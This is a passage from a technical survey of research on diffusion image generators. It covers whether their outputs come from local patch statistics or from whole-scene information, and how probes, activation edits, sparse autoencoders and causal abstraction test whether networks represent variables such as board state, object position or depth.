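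The only quantity Kamb and Ganguli took from the networks was window size. They measured it for each network at each stage and set the formula's window to match. The windows were large at the start, when the noise was heavy, and shrank as the noise cleared. The early windows could therefore help determine the overall arrangement of a picture, even though each prediction depended only on the pixels inside its window.

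The paper's summary reports a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 for the best-matched network on each dataset, while its detailed results range from 0.89 to 0.96 across networks and datasets. This is strong evidence that these networks work much as the critics describe, because a theory that predicts the particular picture a network will generate from particular noise is much less likely to succeed by coincidence than one that predicts a general style. However, the pictures were only 28 or 32 pixels wide and contained little of what makes up an ordinary scene.

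Position within the picture mattered for some subjects. When the researchers joined opposite edges of the digit pictures, which removed the zeros at the border, both the formula and the network produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits. On faces, the U-Net's pictures matched the version of the formula that takes each patch from the same place in the training images, with a median r² of 0.90. The U-Net's window can cover the whole picture, so its output can depend on where each pixel lies. The ResNet's window is at most 17 pixels wide in a 32-pixel picture, and its faces were less well organised.

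The formula also reproduces the familiar mistake of drawing the wrong number of limbs. The networks trained on clothing sometimes drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms or shoes with two toes, and the formula often did the same when given the same noise. Late in generation, the window is less than about five pixels wide, so whether a smudge becomes a trouser leg depends on the few pixels around it and not on how many legs there are elsewhere in the image.

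Short-range correlations explain the mistakes of small convolutional networks very well. Six-fingered hands from commercial generators look like the same fault, but those generators have components that the small networks lack, so the explanation applies to them only by analogy.

### Attention and whole objects

The most important of those parts is attention, which lets a single layer combine information from any two places in a picture, with weights that depend on the picture's content. This breaks the local formula's assumption that each part of the picture depends only on what is nearby. Kamb and Ganguli tried the formula anyway on a U-Net with attention that others had trained on CIFAR10. Over 100 pictures, the median r² between the formula's output and the network's was 0.77, against 0.48 for the perfect predictor, which copies training images.

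The pictures fell into three rough groups. Some were incoherent scenes that looked very similar to the formula's mosaic. Others showed a coherent object but had little visible resemblance to the mosaic. The largest group showed coherent objects that clearly resembled the mosaic, as if the network had cut a foreground object out of it and smoothed the background.

An r² of 0.77 may make the local account look more complete than it is. The measure treats all pixels alike, so two pictures with similar areas of light and dark can have a high r² even if one shows a horse and the other only a blur of similar colours. The difference that local statistics leave unexplained is small in pixels, but it may include most of what a person would mention in describing the picture.

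### Why networks look nearby

In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that locality comes mainly from the training photographs rather than from the design of convolutional networks. They note that a U-Net's window can usually cover the whole picture, and that diffusion transformers, which rely on attention, have no built-in preference for nearby patches. Both still behave locally when trained on varied photographs.

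Their explanation begins with the best prediction a weighted sum of noisy pixels can make. Suppose two pixels have brightness with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and noise with a variance of 1 is added to each. The best prediction of the first pixel's original brightness weights its own noisy value by 0.37 and the other pixel's by 0.28. If the noise variance falls to 0.01, the weights become 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels are uncorrelated, the second weight is 0 at any noise level.

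Distance doesn't appear anywhere in this calculation. In varied photographs, neighbouring pixels are the most strongly correlated, so they get most of the weight, and the window shrinks as the noise falls because each pixel's own value becomes more reliable. For whole pictures, the calculation uses the patterns found by principal components analysis and keeps this share of each:

share kept = variance of the pattern / (variance of the pattern + variance of the noise)

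Lukoianov and colleagues tested the explanation by slightly changing each input pixel and measuring how much each predicted pixel changed. On CIFAR10, a U-Net and a diffusion transformer relied on similar neighbourhoods, which also resembled those of the best weighted sum. On a set of centred human faces, the neighbourhoods stretched across the image and followed correlations such as those between the two eyes.

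They also altered the training data by adding a letter W to every CIFAR10 photograph, always in the same place but in a random colour. In one version the W was so faint that it was hard to see. A U-Net trained on these photographs learned to use a W-shaped set of pixels, many of them far from the pixel it was predicting. This is the best evidence for their view, because the network's design stayed the same and only the correlations in the data changed.

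Their own formula replaces Kamb and Ganguli's square windows with regions calculated from the correlations in the data. They compared several methods with a U-Net without attention, using r² averaged over 128 pictures:

| Method | CIFAR10 | Faces | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor (copies training images) | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Best weighted sum | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Kamb and Ganguli's formula | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
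| Lukoianov and colleagues' formula | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Second U-Net, trained from a different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

A negative value means the method did worse than a uniform patch of average brightness. Kamb and Ganguli's formula fits far less well here than in their own tests, which used different networks and settings, so a close fit can't be assumed even for networks without attention. The second U-Net shows how much of a picture is predictable in principle, and every formula fails to predict a large part of that, especially on digits.

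The gap is smaller with more flexible formulas. In *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood (2026) replaced the hard edge of the window with gradually declining weights, which they tuned to match a trained network. This reduced the error of three earlier formulas on CIFAR10. Combined with extra variants of the training images, it also improved the match on photographs, faces and animals. But the tuning makes the formula partly a description of the network it is supposed to predict.

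Niedoba and colleagues also cite evidence that independently trained diffusion models often generate nearly the same image from the same noise, even when trained on separate halves of a dataset. This fits the idea that the data determine what networks learn. It also suggests that we shouldn't take the patch formulas to mean that a network stores particular patches, since two networks that had stored different ones would be unlikely to agree so closely.

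The ResNet's 17-pixel limit shows that design still matters. Design seems to set the maximum distance over which a network can use information, while the training data largely determine how much of that range it uses. A network that relies on nearby pixels only because of its training photographs could learn longer dependencies from other photographs, as the W experiment showed.

### The stage at which a window is too small

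A small window can work for most of the generation process and still fail at one stage. At t = 0.01, all 4,096 pixels in a 64-by-64 picture of one of the two walls typically give odds of only about 4 to 3 on which wall it is, so ignoring distant pixels loses little information. At t = 0.8, nine pixels are enough to identify the wall. At t = 0.2, the whole picture is enough but nine pixels give odds of only 1.5 to 1, so a network with a small window misses much of the available information.

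Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diffusion Models and Phases of Data Distributions*, made this idea general. They divide a picture into a small region, a ring of width r around it, and everything else. They then ask how much everything else would still reveal about the region to someone who already knew the ring. Suppose this remaining information shrinks with the width of the ring at least as fast as

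γ × exp(−r / ξ)

where γ is a constant and ξ is a length. They prove that a window can then do the job if it is several times as wide as ξ. If ξ grows to the size of the picture, no small window will do.

For handwritten digits, they estimated that the remaining information was small for clean pictures and for pure noise, and peaked when noise made up about 30% to 40% of the mixture (t between 0.6 and 0.7). They then trained networks with windows seven pixels wide, a quarter of the picture's width. These networks produced no recognisable digits when used throughout generation. Results were as good as with the whole picture throughout when they used a network with access to the whole picture only while noise made up 20% to 50% of the mixture, and the small windows the rest of the time. The reverse arrangement made many digits unrecognisable. They judged the results by eye from 64 samples of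 each kind, but the differences were large.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, ran similar tests on two much larger systems, both diffusion transformers. DiT-XL generates images of a named category, and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium generates images from text. The researchers limited the attention between image patches to a window, without training new networks. Each patch kept its access to the category or text.

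When asked for a golden retriever, DiT-XL with full attention drew one clean dog. With attention limited throughout to windows seven patches wide, nearly half the width of the 16-patch image, it drew several small dogs that merged into one another. Restoring full attention only in the middle of the denoising process, from 0.2 to 0.7 on a scale where 1 is pure noise, kept the dog much more coherent than restoring it only outside that range. Errors were lowest when a shorter stretch of full attention was centred near 0.4.

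Zhang and colleagues found that the same stretch matters for the category. They added noise to a finished picture and had the network restore it without the category as input. At noise levels up to about 0.5, DiT-XL usually restored a picture of the same category, but at higher levels it often produced something else. In Stable Diffusion 3, this change occurred close to pure noise, as did the stage at which local attention gave the wrong prediction. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore seems to need the whole picture mostly at the very start of generation, when the subject of the image is determined.

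A network trained with full attention may perform badly without it, whatever information the picture contains, so removing it might exaggerate the need for distant context. Information could also pass from one window to the next through successive layers, which might hide some of that need. Hu and colleagues avoided the first problem by training their networks with small windows from the start, but those networks generated only digits and clothing.

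Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakdown of Local Denoising as Semantic Speciation*, suggest why the two stages might coincide. In a collection of zebra and leopard photographs, stripes on one side of a picture make stripes on the other side more likely, because both depend on the species. They assume that knowing the category always removes at least a fixed fraction of such dependence between distant regions. From this they prove that the stage where small windows fail lies within the stage where the picture commits to a category. They also found that a text description reduced the average difference between local and full predictions in Stable Diffusion 3, as the assumption implies.

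They mention an exception to their assumption, which is that knowing the total number of objects makes distant regions more dependent. If a picture must contain exactly two legs, finding both on the left rules out a leg on the right, and learning that the picture shows trousers doesn't remove this dependence. A generator could therefore get the category right early and still draw a third leg later, when its predictions depend mostly on nearby pixels.

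### Long-range dependencies and memory

A network that uses the whole picture could keep it coherent by remembering how particular training images fitted together, as LOOK-UP would.

Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, looked for this by comparing how well diffusion models remove noise from training images and from unseen ones. Their measure is

gap = (error on unseen images − error on training images) / error on training images

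If the error is 0.10 on training images and 0.12 on unseen ones, the gap relative to the training error is 0.2. For every model and dataset tested, the gap grew with longer training and larger networks. It was widest at intermediate noise levels.

They then used a model trained on 64-by-64-pixel photographs to remove noise from small overlapping squares separately, and averaged the results where the squares overlapped. The gap shrank greatly. Their explanation is that local patterns such as fur or grass recur in many photographs, while the way distant parts fit together is often specific to one photograph, which makes it harder for a network to learn as a general rule and easier to memorise.

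This is a serious problem for the argument that good prediction must recover the scene. Training led the model to use long-range dependencies, and at least some of what it learned was specific to the training images, though the experiment doesn't show that all of it was. A model with less information also makes more errors on training images, so a gap expressed as a fraction of that error would shrink for that reason alone. The gap was also much smaller for models trained on ImageNet than for those trained on the smaller CIFAR sets, so more data probably shifts the balance from memorization towards general rules, which would make the fault one of degree.

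### Which generators the local account covers

The local account works best for networks without attention that generate small images of digits, clothing, faces or single objects, when its window size is measured from the network. For the CIFAR10 network with attention, it predicts the broad arrangement of light and colour fairly well but often gets the object wrong. It fails for DiT-XL if the windows stay small throughout generation, although most of the process may still be nearly local.

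Older versions of Stable Diffusion seem to need whole-picture attention less than DiT-XL does. According to *Can We Achieve Efficient Diffusion without Self-Attention?* (2025), Stable Diffusion still drew coherent, good-looking pictures when the researchers replaced all its self-attention with windows 13 positions wide. This is weaker evidence of local drawing than it seems, because the network also works on shrunken versions of the picture, where the same window covers much more of the scene, and because the text prompt reaches every part.

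Even where a few patches are enough to predict another, they need not be the nearest ones. Kang, Chen and Cheng (2026), in *How Do DiTs Denoise?*, tested the diffusion transformers from Li and He's work, which divide a photograph into 256 patches. When a network could use only a selection of patches to predict each one, its error fell quickly as more were added. Under heavy noise, choosing the nearest patches worked about as well as any other choice. Under light noise, the best 32 patches were the ones that attention weighted most in that particular photograph. A smaller network's choice of patches also helped a larger one. So the patches these networks use depend on what the picture shows, which a formula with a fixed window for each position and noise level cannot reproduce.

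These studies did not test video generators or the large commercial image systems, and no formula yet predicts individual pictures from DiT-XL or Stable Diffusion 3. For systems of that size, the evidence supports a narrower claim than the critics make, which is that much of the detail may come from short-range correlations, while the choice and placement of objects depend on information from across the picture.

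## What probes, interventions and edits can verify

A generator that uses the whole picture to place objects might compute where a lamp is and draw every shadow to match, or it might have stored many patterns that link distant patches. Researchers can seldom tell which from the pictures alone. They can alter input pixels to measure how far across the image each pixel's influence extends, but they have to examine the network's internal activity to find out what it computes from those pixels.

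### Reading, removing and setting a variable

The earlier photograph shows a ball on a table, with a lamp at the left or right edge. If a probe can read the lamp's position from the generator's activity, that is the weakest evidence that the generator represents the lamp, because the generator may not use that information.

Removing the variable is a stronger test. Researchers alter the activity until the probe can no longer tell left from right, then check whether the shadows get worse. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, describe one such method, amnesic probing. If the shadows get worse, the network was using something that the researchers removed, but it may not have been the lamp's position, because the same activity could also encode how bright the table is.

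The strongest test is to change the network's activity from "lamp on the left" to "lamp on the right" and let it finish the picture. If the lamp's position can be edited this way, the shadow moves to the ball's left, the highlight moves to its right, and the ball stays where it was. General damage to the network would almost never produce that combination.

### What a probe can learn by itself

A linear probe only multiplies and adds, but researchers also use small neural networks as probes, which can compute much more. A large enough network could learn to estimate depth from a photograph's raw pixels, yet nobody would conclude that the pixels represent depth. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, make the general point that if a network's activity preserves all the information in its input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn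 any task from it.

Their remedy is to test the same probe on a control task that only the probe could have learned. They studied ELMo, a language network, and the real task was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. Ordinary text contains no trace of these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

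| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do the real task equally well, but the success of the 1,000-unit network is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also rank layers differently from accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

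*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control task. In English "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same random label, so a probe does best by memorising the labels, and the task is nothing like natural language. The objection is fair if the random labels are meant to model language, but they still show how much a probe can memorise.

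A similar control for an image generator could assign a random distance to each kind of object, such as 3 metres for every chair and 7 metres for every dog. If a probe learned these distances as easily as the real ones, its success on the real ones would be poor evidence that the generator represents depth. Researchers can also fit the probe to an untrained network, or to the raw input, to see how much the generator's training improved the probe's accuracy.

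### From reading to editing

A linear probe can also serve as an editor. Let z be the list of numbers that describes the network's activity, W the probe's weights, s the current reading and s* the wanted one. The edited activity is

z* = z + W⁺(s* − s)

The pseudoinverse of W, W⁺, is the smallest change to z that raises the reading by one. Suppose z = (1, 3) and W = (2, 0). The reading is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Adding 0.5 to the first number in z raises the reading by one, so W⁺ = (0.5, 0). If the target is 6, the reading has to rise by 4, so the first number rises by 2 and z* = (3, 3). The new reading is 2 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 6. The second number doesn't affect the reading, so it stays at 3.

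The formula guarantees what the probe will read after the edit, but not that the image will change to match. Suppose the second number is the first plus 2 in every training image, and the next layer places the shadow using only the second. The probe would be perfectly accurate, because the two numbers always change together. After the edit, the probe would read 6, but the shadow would not move, since the edit leaves the second number unchanged.

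### Two worlds with a known state

Edits to a photograph are hard to judge because nobody has a picture of what the changed scene would really look like, for example with a lamp moved. Brodjian and colleagues used two artificial worlds whose true state they could change, so they could calculate the right answer to every edit. In each world they trained a transformer with about 25 million weights to predict the next observation.

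One world is Othello, a game on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a token so that it encloses a line of the opponent's tokens, which then change colour. The network received only lists of moves from games played at random, never a board. The best possible prediction gives equal probability to every legal move. An edit flips the colour of one token after 20 moves, and the right answer is the set of moves that would then be legal. Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on three simpler versions of the game:

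- **Adjacent placement with flipping.** A token may go next to any token of the player's own colour. Flips still happen but are rarer, at 0.27 tokens per move instead of 2.2.
- **Adjacent placement without flipping.** Tokens keep their colour for the whole game.
- **Standard placement without flipping.** Every game fills the same checkerboard in a different order, so a token's cell determines its colour.

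The other world, Rayworld, is closer to video. Two discs drift at constant speed across a flat area, and an observer views them along 128 rays. Each ray records the brightness of the nearest disc it hits (0.4 or 0.8), or 0 if it hits neither, so a frame is a row of 128 numbers. The rays don't record distance directly, but a distant disc covers fewer rays than a near one, and one disc can hide the other. In some versions the discs vanish for up to 12 frames at a time, or the observer has only 16, 8 or 5 rays. An edit changes one disc's position but not its velocity.

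### Steering and the inverse map

Brodjian and colleagues compared three editors. Two of them steer the network using a probe:

- **Probe injection** applies the formula above at one layer.
- **Gradient steering** uses a small neural network as the probe. It adjusts the activity in 100 small steps, each of which brings the probe's reading closer to the target, and repeats this at every later layer.

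The third, the **inverse map**, replaces the probe with a small network that learns to predict the main network's activity from the true state of the world. To make an edit, the researchers give this small network the changed state and overwrite the main network's activity at one layer with the prediction. The small network learns only from ordinary pairs of state and activity, not from the results of edits.

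They scored each edit by comparing the network's new prediction with the true next observation in the original world and in the edited one:

edit index = (error against original − error against edited) / (error against original + error against edited)

The errors are measured only on the parts of the observation that the edit should change. If the error is 0.3 against the original world and 0.1 against the edited one, the index is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5. A perfect edit scores +1, and an edit that leaves an accurate prediction unchanged scores close to −1. A second measure, edit fidelity, is the fraction by which the edit reduces the error over the whole observation. It is low for edits that move the disc but make the rest of the prediction worse. An edit counted as a success if the index was at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

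The table gives the edit index for each editor. The probe score is for a linear probe, where 1 means its readings are perfect and 0 means they are no better than a guess that ignores the network.

| World | Probe score | Probe injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, adjacent with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
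| Othello, adjacent without flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Othello, standard without flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 rays | 0.872 | −0.10 | −0.16 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, vanishing discs | 0.907 | +0.02 | −0.09 | +0.51 |
| Rayworld, 8 rays | 0.886 | +0.21 | −0.07 | +0.71 |
| Rayworld, 5 rays | 0.850 | +0.14 | −0.10 | +0.81 |

All three editors worked on standard Othello. The network had never received a board, yet researchers could edit its internal state as if it were one. This is a clear example of a network learning the structure behind its data from prediction alone.

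Probe scores are a poor predictor of the other results. On the checkerboard version, the linear probe was perfectly accurate, but every edit failed. The probe was just as accurate on an untrained network, because the list of moves reveals each token's colour. Predicting the next move never requires a separate record of colour, and no training game shows what would happen if a token had the other colour.

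In the version with adjacent placement and no flips, colour does affect which moves are legal. Both kinds of steering still failed, and so did the inverse map fitted to all stages of the game at once. Fitting the map only to positions after move 20 raised its index to +0.86. That map also worked a few moves earlier or later if the same player was about to move, but failed whenever it was the other player's turn. So the network had a usable record of colours, apparently in a form that depended on whose turn it was.

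In every version of Rayworld, both kinds of steering failed to change the discs' positions, while the inverse map succeeded. With 128 rays, probe injection moved the probe's reading exactly to the new position, but the disc in the predicted frame did not move. Training also accounts for little of the high probe scores, since a neural-network probe on the same version scored 0.97 on the trained network and 0.95 on an untrained one.

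Steering worked better when the target was a disc's appearance rather than its position. Brodjian and colleagues grouped all the positions from which a disc lights the same rays, and fitted new probes to identify the group. With five rays, the index for gradient steering rose from −0.10 to +0.60. Grouping alone accounted for some of the gain. With eight rays, evenly spaced groups raised the index from −0.07 to between +0.35 and +0.39, while groups based on appearance raised it to +0.59. The network therefore seems to represent how a disc looks to the observer more than where it is.

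### How the two networks reach their predictions

The Othello network seems to build its representation of the board about halfway through its eight blocks of layers and predict from that. Probe injection and the inverse map worked best after the fourth or fifth block. Predictions barely got worse when the researchers stopped the last two blocks from using earlier moves, but got clearly worse when they did this from the fifth block onwards.

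The Rayworld network has no such halfway stage. A rough version of the next frame appeared after the third block, and most of the frame after the fifth. The inverse map succeeded by writing an approximation of this unfinished frame into the network. The map took the disc's position as input and computed the appearance itself, so its success does not show that the network has a variable for position.

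The researchers checked that the inverse map did more than retrieve similar examples by overwriting the activity with the average of the ten most similar training states. This gave an index of +0.33, compared with +0.59 for the map. They also ran the network on a full history of the edited world and copied the resulting activity into the original run. This gave +0.91, so the network has states that produce the moved disc, although the researchers did not reach them using the probes.

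None of these edits lasted by itself. A transformer rereads all the earlier frames at each step, and those frames still showed the disc on its old path. One frame after a successful edit, the index had fallen to −0.63. To make the change last, the researchers had to rewrite the earlier frames to match it. A simulator such as a video game would need only the one change.

### Causal states

To explain why some variables are editable, Brodjian and colleagues use an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how much a predictor has to remember. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

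P(future | history A, inputs) = P(future | history B, inputs), for all possible inputs

The inputs are anything set from outside, such as the camera's next viewpoint. The causal state is the least information a network must keep to predict as well as possible. It never needs more detail than the true state of the world and can have less.

In checkerboard Othello, knowing which cells are full is enough to predict the next move, so the network doesn't need to track the colour of the pieces. In standard Othello, Brodjian and colleagues suggest, few summaries simpler than the board would predict the next move equally well, so the network has to build something like the board. In Rayworld, they suspect that the network can make its predictions by shifting the recent frames along, without working out where the discs are.

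The Rayworld networks had already closed at least 99% of the gap between a predictor that ignores the history and the best possible one, so more data or a larger network would add almost no training pressure to represent positions. If the explanation is right, their lack of a position variable is a difference in kind that comes from the training task, not from the network's design.

It also implies that a different task could supply the variable. In a further experiment, each frame came from a new viewpoint, and the network had to settle on an internal state before it received the next viewpoint. With 8 rays, the index rose from +0.21 to +0.55 for probe injection and from −0.07 to +0.42 for gradient steering. With 128 rays, the gains were smaller, and neither editing method reached the threshold for success. The gain disappeared when the network could look back over the whole history after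 receiving the viewpoint. Showing five fixed viewpoints in every frame made positions easier to read but did not help steering.

So the gain seems to come from having to prepare for any possible view. Video from moving cameras might require something similar of a generator, but diffusion models often process all the frames of a clip together, which is closer to the version in which the gain disappeared.

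Brodjian and colleagues prove that allowing more possible inputs can only make causal states more detailed. The link between causal states and what researchers can edit remains a hypothesis, though the viewpoint experiment supports it. The team tested one transformer design in two small worlds and notes that diffusion models may behave differently.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes can find only variables that researchers have thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from the model's activity, without labels. It rebuilds the activity as a weighted sum of a few features, as Olshausen and Field's program rebuilt patches of photographs. One layer calculates the weights and sets all but the largest few to zero, another adds up the weighted features, and training adjusts both layers to make the sum match the original activity.

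Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, did this for SDXL Turbo, a diffusion model that can generate a picture in one to four steps. The best version rebuilt a list of 1,280 numbers at each of 16 by 16 positions in the picture, using at most 160 of 5,120 features for each list. Each feature therefore has a map of where in the picture it is active.

Researchers switch a feature on by adding it to the activity in a chosen region. Surkov and colleagues found that one part of SDXL Turbo mainly affected detail and another mainly affected colour and style. A third seemed to control composition, but they judged this by looking at pictures, and their systematic test seldom selected that part's features.

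For that test, they generated two pictures from the same noise with nearly identical prompts, one for a pig and one for a bunny, and moved the most distinctive features of one animal into the run for the other, which produced a blend of the two. Across nine kinds of edit, features changed the picture in the intended way more efficiently than single units did, except at deleting objects, which sometimes reappeared elsewhere. But copying all the activity in the region, without any autoencoder, also worked very well. The experiment is good evidence that activity in these layers controls what appears in the picture, but weaker evidence that the network computes with these particular features.

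In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied how features develop during generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. An automatic system labelled each feature with the objects that tended to appear where it was active. From the features active during the first of 50 steps, the researchers predicted where each object in the prompt would end up. The average overlap between predicted and actual regions (shared area divided by total area covered) was about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means sharing about 41% of their area. That is only a rough layout, but the network's own prediction of the picture showed nothing recognisable at that stage.

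Tinaz and colleagues then edited the features. To force a dog into the top left of a picture, they added the "dog" features there and subtracted them everywhere else. This worked early in generation, for dogs, bees and books. Halfway through, it no longer moved objects, and in one picture it turned a teacup into a book. Style edits made early scrambled the layout without producing the style, but those made halfway through gave the picture a cartoon look and left the objects in place. Near the end, every edit changed only fine texture. A researcher who tested only one stage could easily have concluded that the network had no editable layout, or no editable style.

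*SharedSAE* (2026) uses one dictionary of features for all stages of generation and several parts of the network. As the noise clears, the activity linked to a concept moves from earlier parts to later ones. After the researchers erased the features for nudity, a detector found nudity in only one of the pictures generated from prompts designed to elicit it. However, when they traced the features, they also found remnants of erased concepts inside the network, so a concept's absence from the pictures does not prove that it is gone from the network.

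Researchers can also use autoencoders to compare generated pictures with real ones. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a separate network that analyses images. Four generators produced too few bird feeders and DVD discs, and too many palm trees and wooden backgrounds, for their prompts. Because the features belong to DINOv2, this reveals gaps in what the generators draw but does not show what they represent.

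The editable features in these studies mostly concern what a picture contains, its style and where things lie on the canvas. A dog in the top left could be near the camera or far away, so moving it there does not test whether the model represents depth or viewpoint.

### Plausible features in random networks

Features can look meaningful even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted sparse autoencoders to trained language networks and to copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted where the feature would be active. In many settings the scores were similar for trained and random networks, especially for larger networks.

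One explanation is that the text already has a sparse structure, with most words and topics appearing rarely, and that random weights largely preserve this structure. One difference was that in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests they were more abstract. In random networks, they mostly kept responding to one or a few words.

These results concern language, and the problem may be less serious elsewhere. Heap and colleagues cite a study of chess in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Edits are also less vulnerable than descriptions, because an image generator with random weights produces only noise, and adding a "dog" feature to it will not produce a dog. But feature labels, like probes, still need comparison with an untrained network.

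### Many explanations for one network

Some researchers make the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. The usual standard for this claim is causal abstraction, which roughly requires that changing one of the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network's activity. To test this, researchers need a map that determines which part of the activity matches which variable. They then run the network on two inputs, copy the part that matches a variable from one run into the other, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm.

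Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the result depends heavily on the map. They prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input. In their experiments, the task was to name the recipient in sentences where two people find something and one gives it to the other. With a flexible map, language networks with random weights, which could not do the task, matched an algorithm for it 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in fully trained networks.

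Hewitt and Liang found the same problem with probes, because a flexible map can perform computation that researchers then credit to the network. A successful edit is better evidence when the map is simple, or when the researchers fitted it without using the results of edits, as Brodjian and colleagues did. Even then, as Rayworld shows, the map may supply part of the computation.

Simple maps do not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to calculate "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate this, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different subsets of its connections that did the task perfectly on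 their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 possible locations in total.

More explanations fit larger networks, but training on several tasks at once reduced the number. Similarly, in the experiment with unknown viewpoints, a more demanding task made the network's state easier to identify. Real generators do far more than one task, so the problem may be less severe in them than in tiny networks, but they are too large to search exhaustively to check.

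Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who wants to control a generator may be content with any explanation that predicts the effects of edits. If the question is whether a generator represents scenes, the answer depends on how the explanations differ. If the network uses the lamp's position in all of them, and they differ only in which units hold it, the difference matters little. If one involves the lamp's position and another only a set of typical shadow patterns, researchers need an edit for which the two predict different pictures, such as moving the lamp to a place where it never appeared in training.

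### Why absence is harder to show

A successful edit shows that a network has a state that works like the variable researchers are looking for, at least in the cases tested. An edit may fail only because they looked in the wrong place or at the wrong stage, or used the wrong kind of editor. In Stable Diffusion, some connections bypass the layer that Tinaz and colleagues edited. The team suspects this is why it needed very strong edits to move objects.

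Among these studies, checkerboard Othello provides the strongest evidence that a network lacks a variable. It follows from the game's rules that a network can predict perfectly without a separate record of colour, and all three editors failed to find one. Nobody has a complete set of rules for photographs, so a similar argument about depth or light would be much less rigorous. Researchers could strengthen it by trying several kinds of editor at several stages of generation, and by showing that the same methods find the variable in a network known to have it.

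### Meaning and experience

An edit shows what a state does in the finished network. Landau and Keren think a state's causal role helps determine what it represents, so they could treat a successful edit as direct evidence that a state represents the lamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière also care about why training preserved the state, which an edit can't show. If copies of the network saved during training showed that the state appeared just as the network got better at drawing shadows, that would be some evidence that training preserved it because it tracked the lamp.

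If experience is more than using information to plan and think, probes and edits are no better evidence of experience than VERA's success with the robot arm.

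## Whether image generators represent the geometry of a scene

Stable Diffusion was trained on photographs without depth measurements, so if the network represents depth, it must have learned to do so while learning to generate images. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen and colleagues used probes and edits to test whether it does.

### Depth and foreground in Stable Diffusion

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 15 steps for each, and kept 617 after removing offensive images, corrupted ones and flat drawings with no depth. Generated scenes have no measured depth, so they used the network MiDaS to estimate how near each pixel was and another, TRACER, to outline the main foreground object. They trained linear probes to predict these estimates from the generator's activity on 246 of the pictures, then tested the probes on the other 371.

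The score for the foreground object was

Dice = 2 × shared area / (predicted area + actual area)

The overlap score for two outlines of equal size is the fraction of their area that they share. At the last step, the probes averaged 0.85, while the best probe on a copy of the network with random weights reached 0.30. The depth error was 0.47, compared with 0.95 for the best probe on the random-weight copy.

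By denoising step 5, the probes scored 0.84 for the foreground and had a depth error of 0.53. In one example, a probe outlined the object at step 2, when a person would see only noise. TRACER found nothing in the unfinished pictures, and MiDaS did not recover the layout of a hotel room until step 11, though a probe recovered it by step 5. The comparison was uneven because Stable Diffusion was trained to remove noise, but it shows that the generator determines the rough layout long before the picture is recognisable.

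Chen and colleagues found information about depth mostly in the attention layers. They found much less in the convolutional layers, except where the network had shrunk the picture to 8 by 8 positions, so that a convolution's small window covered much of it. This fits the idea that judging depth takes evidence from across the picture.

To test whether the generator used its internal record of the scene's geometry, the researchers edited its internal activity during the first five steps, keeping the prompt and starting noise the same. The edits were meant to shift the foreground outline by 90 to 120 pixels in a picture 512 pixels wide. Across 1,855 edits, the median overlap between the requested outline and the object in the new picture was 0.69, compared with 0.46 if the edits had done nothing. When they shifted the whole depth map in the same way, the median error between the requested depth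 and the depth in the new picture fell from 1.02 to 0.63.

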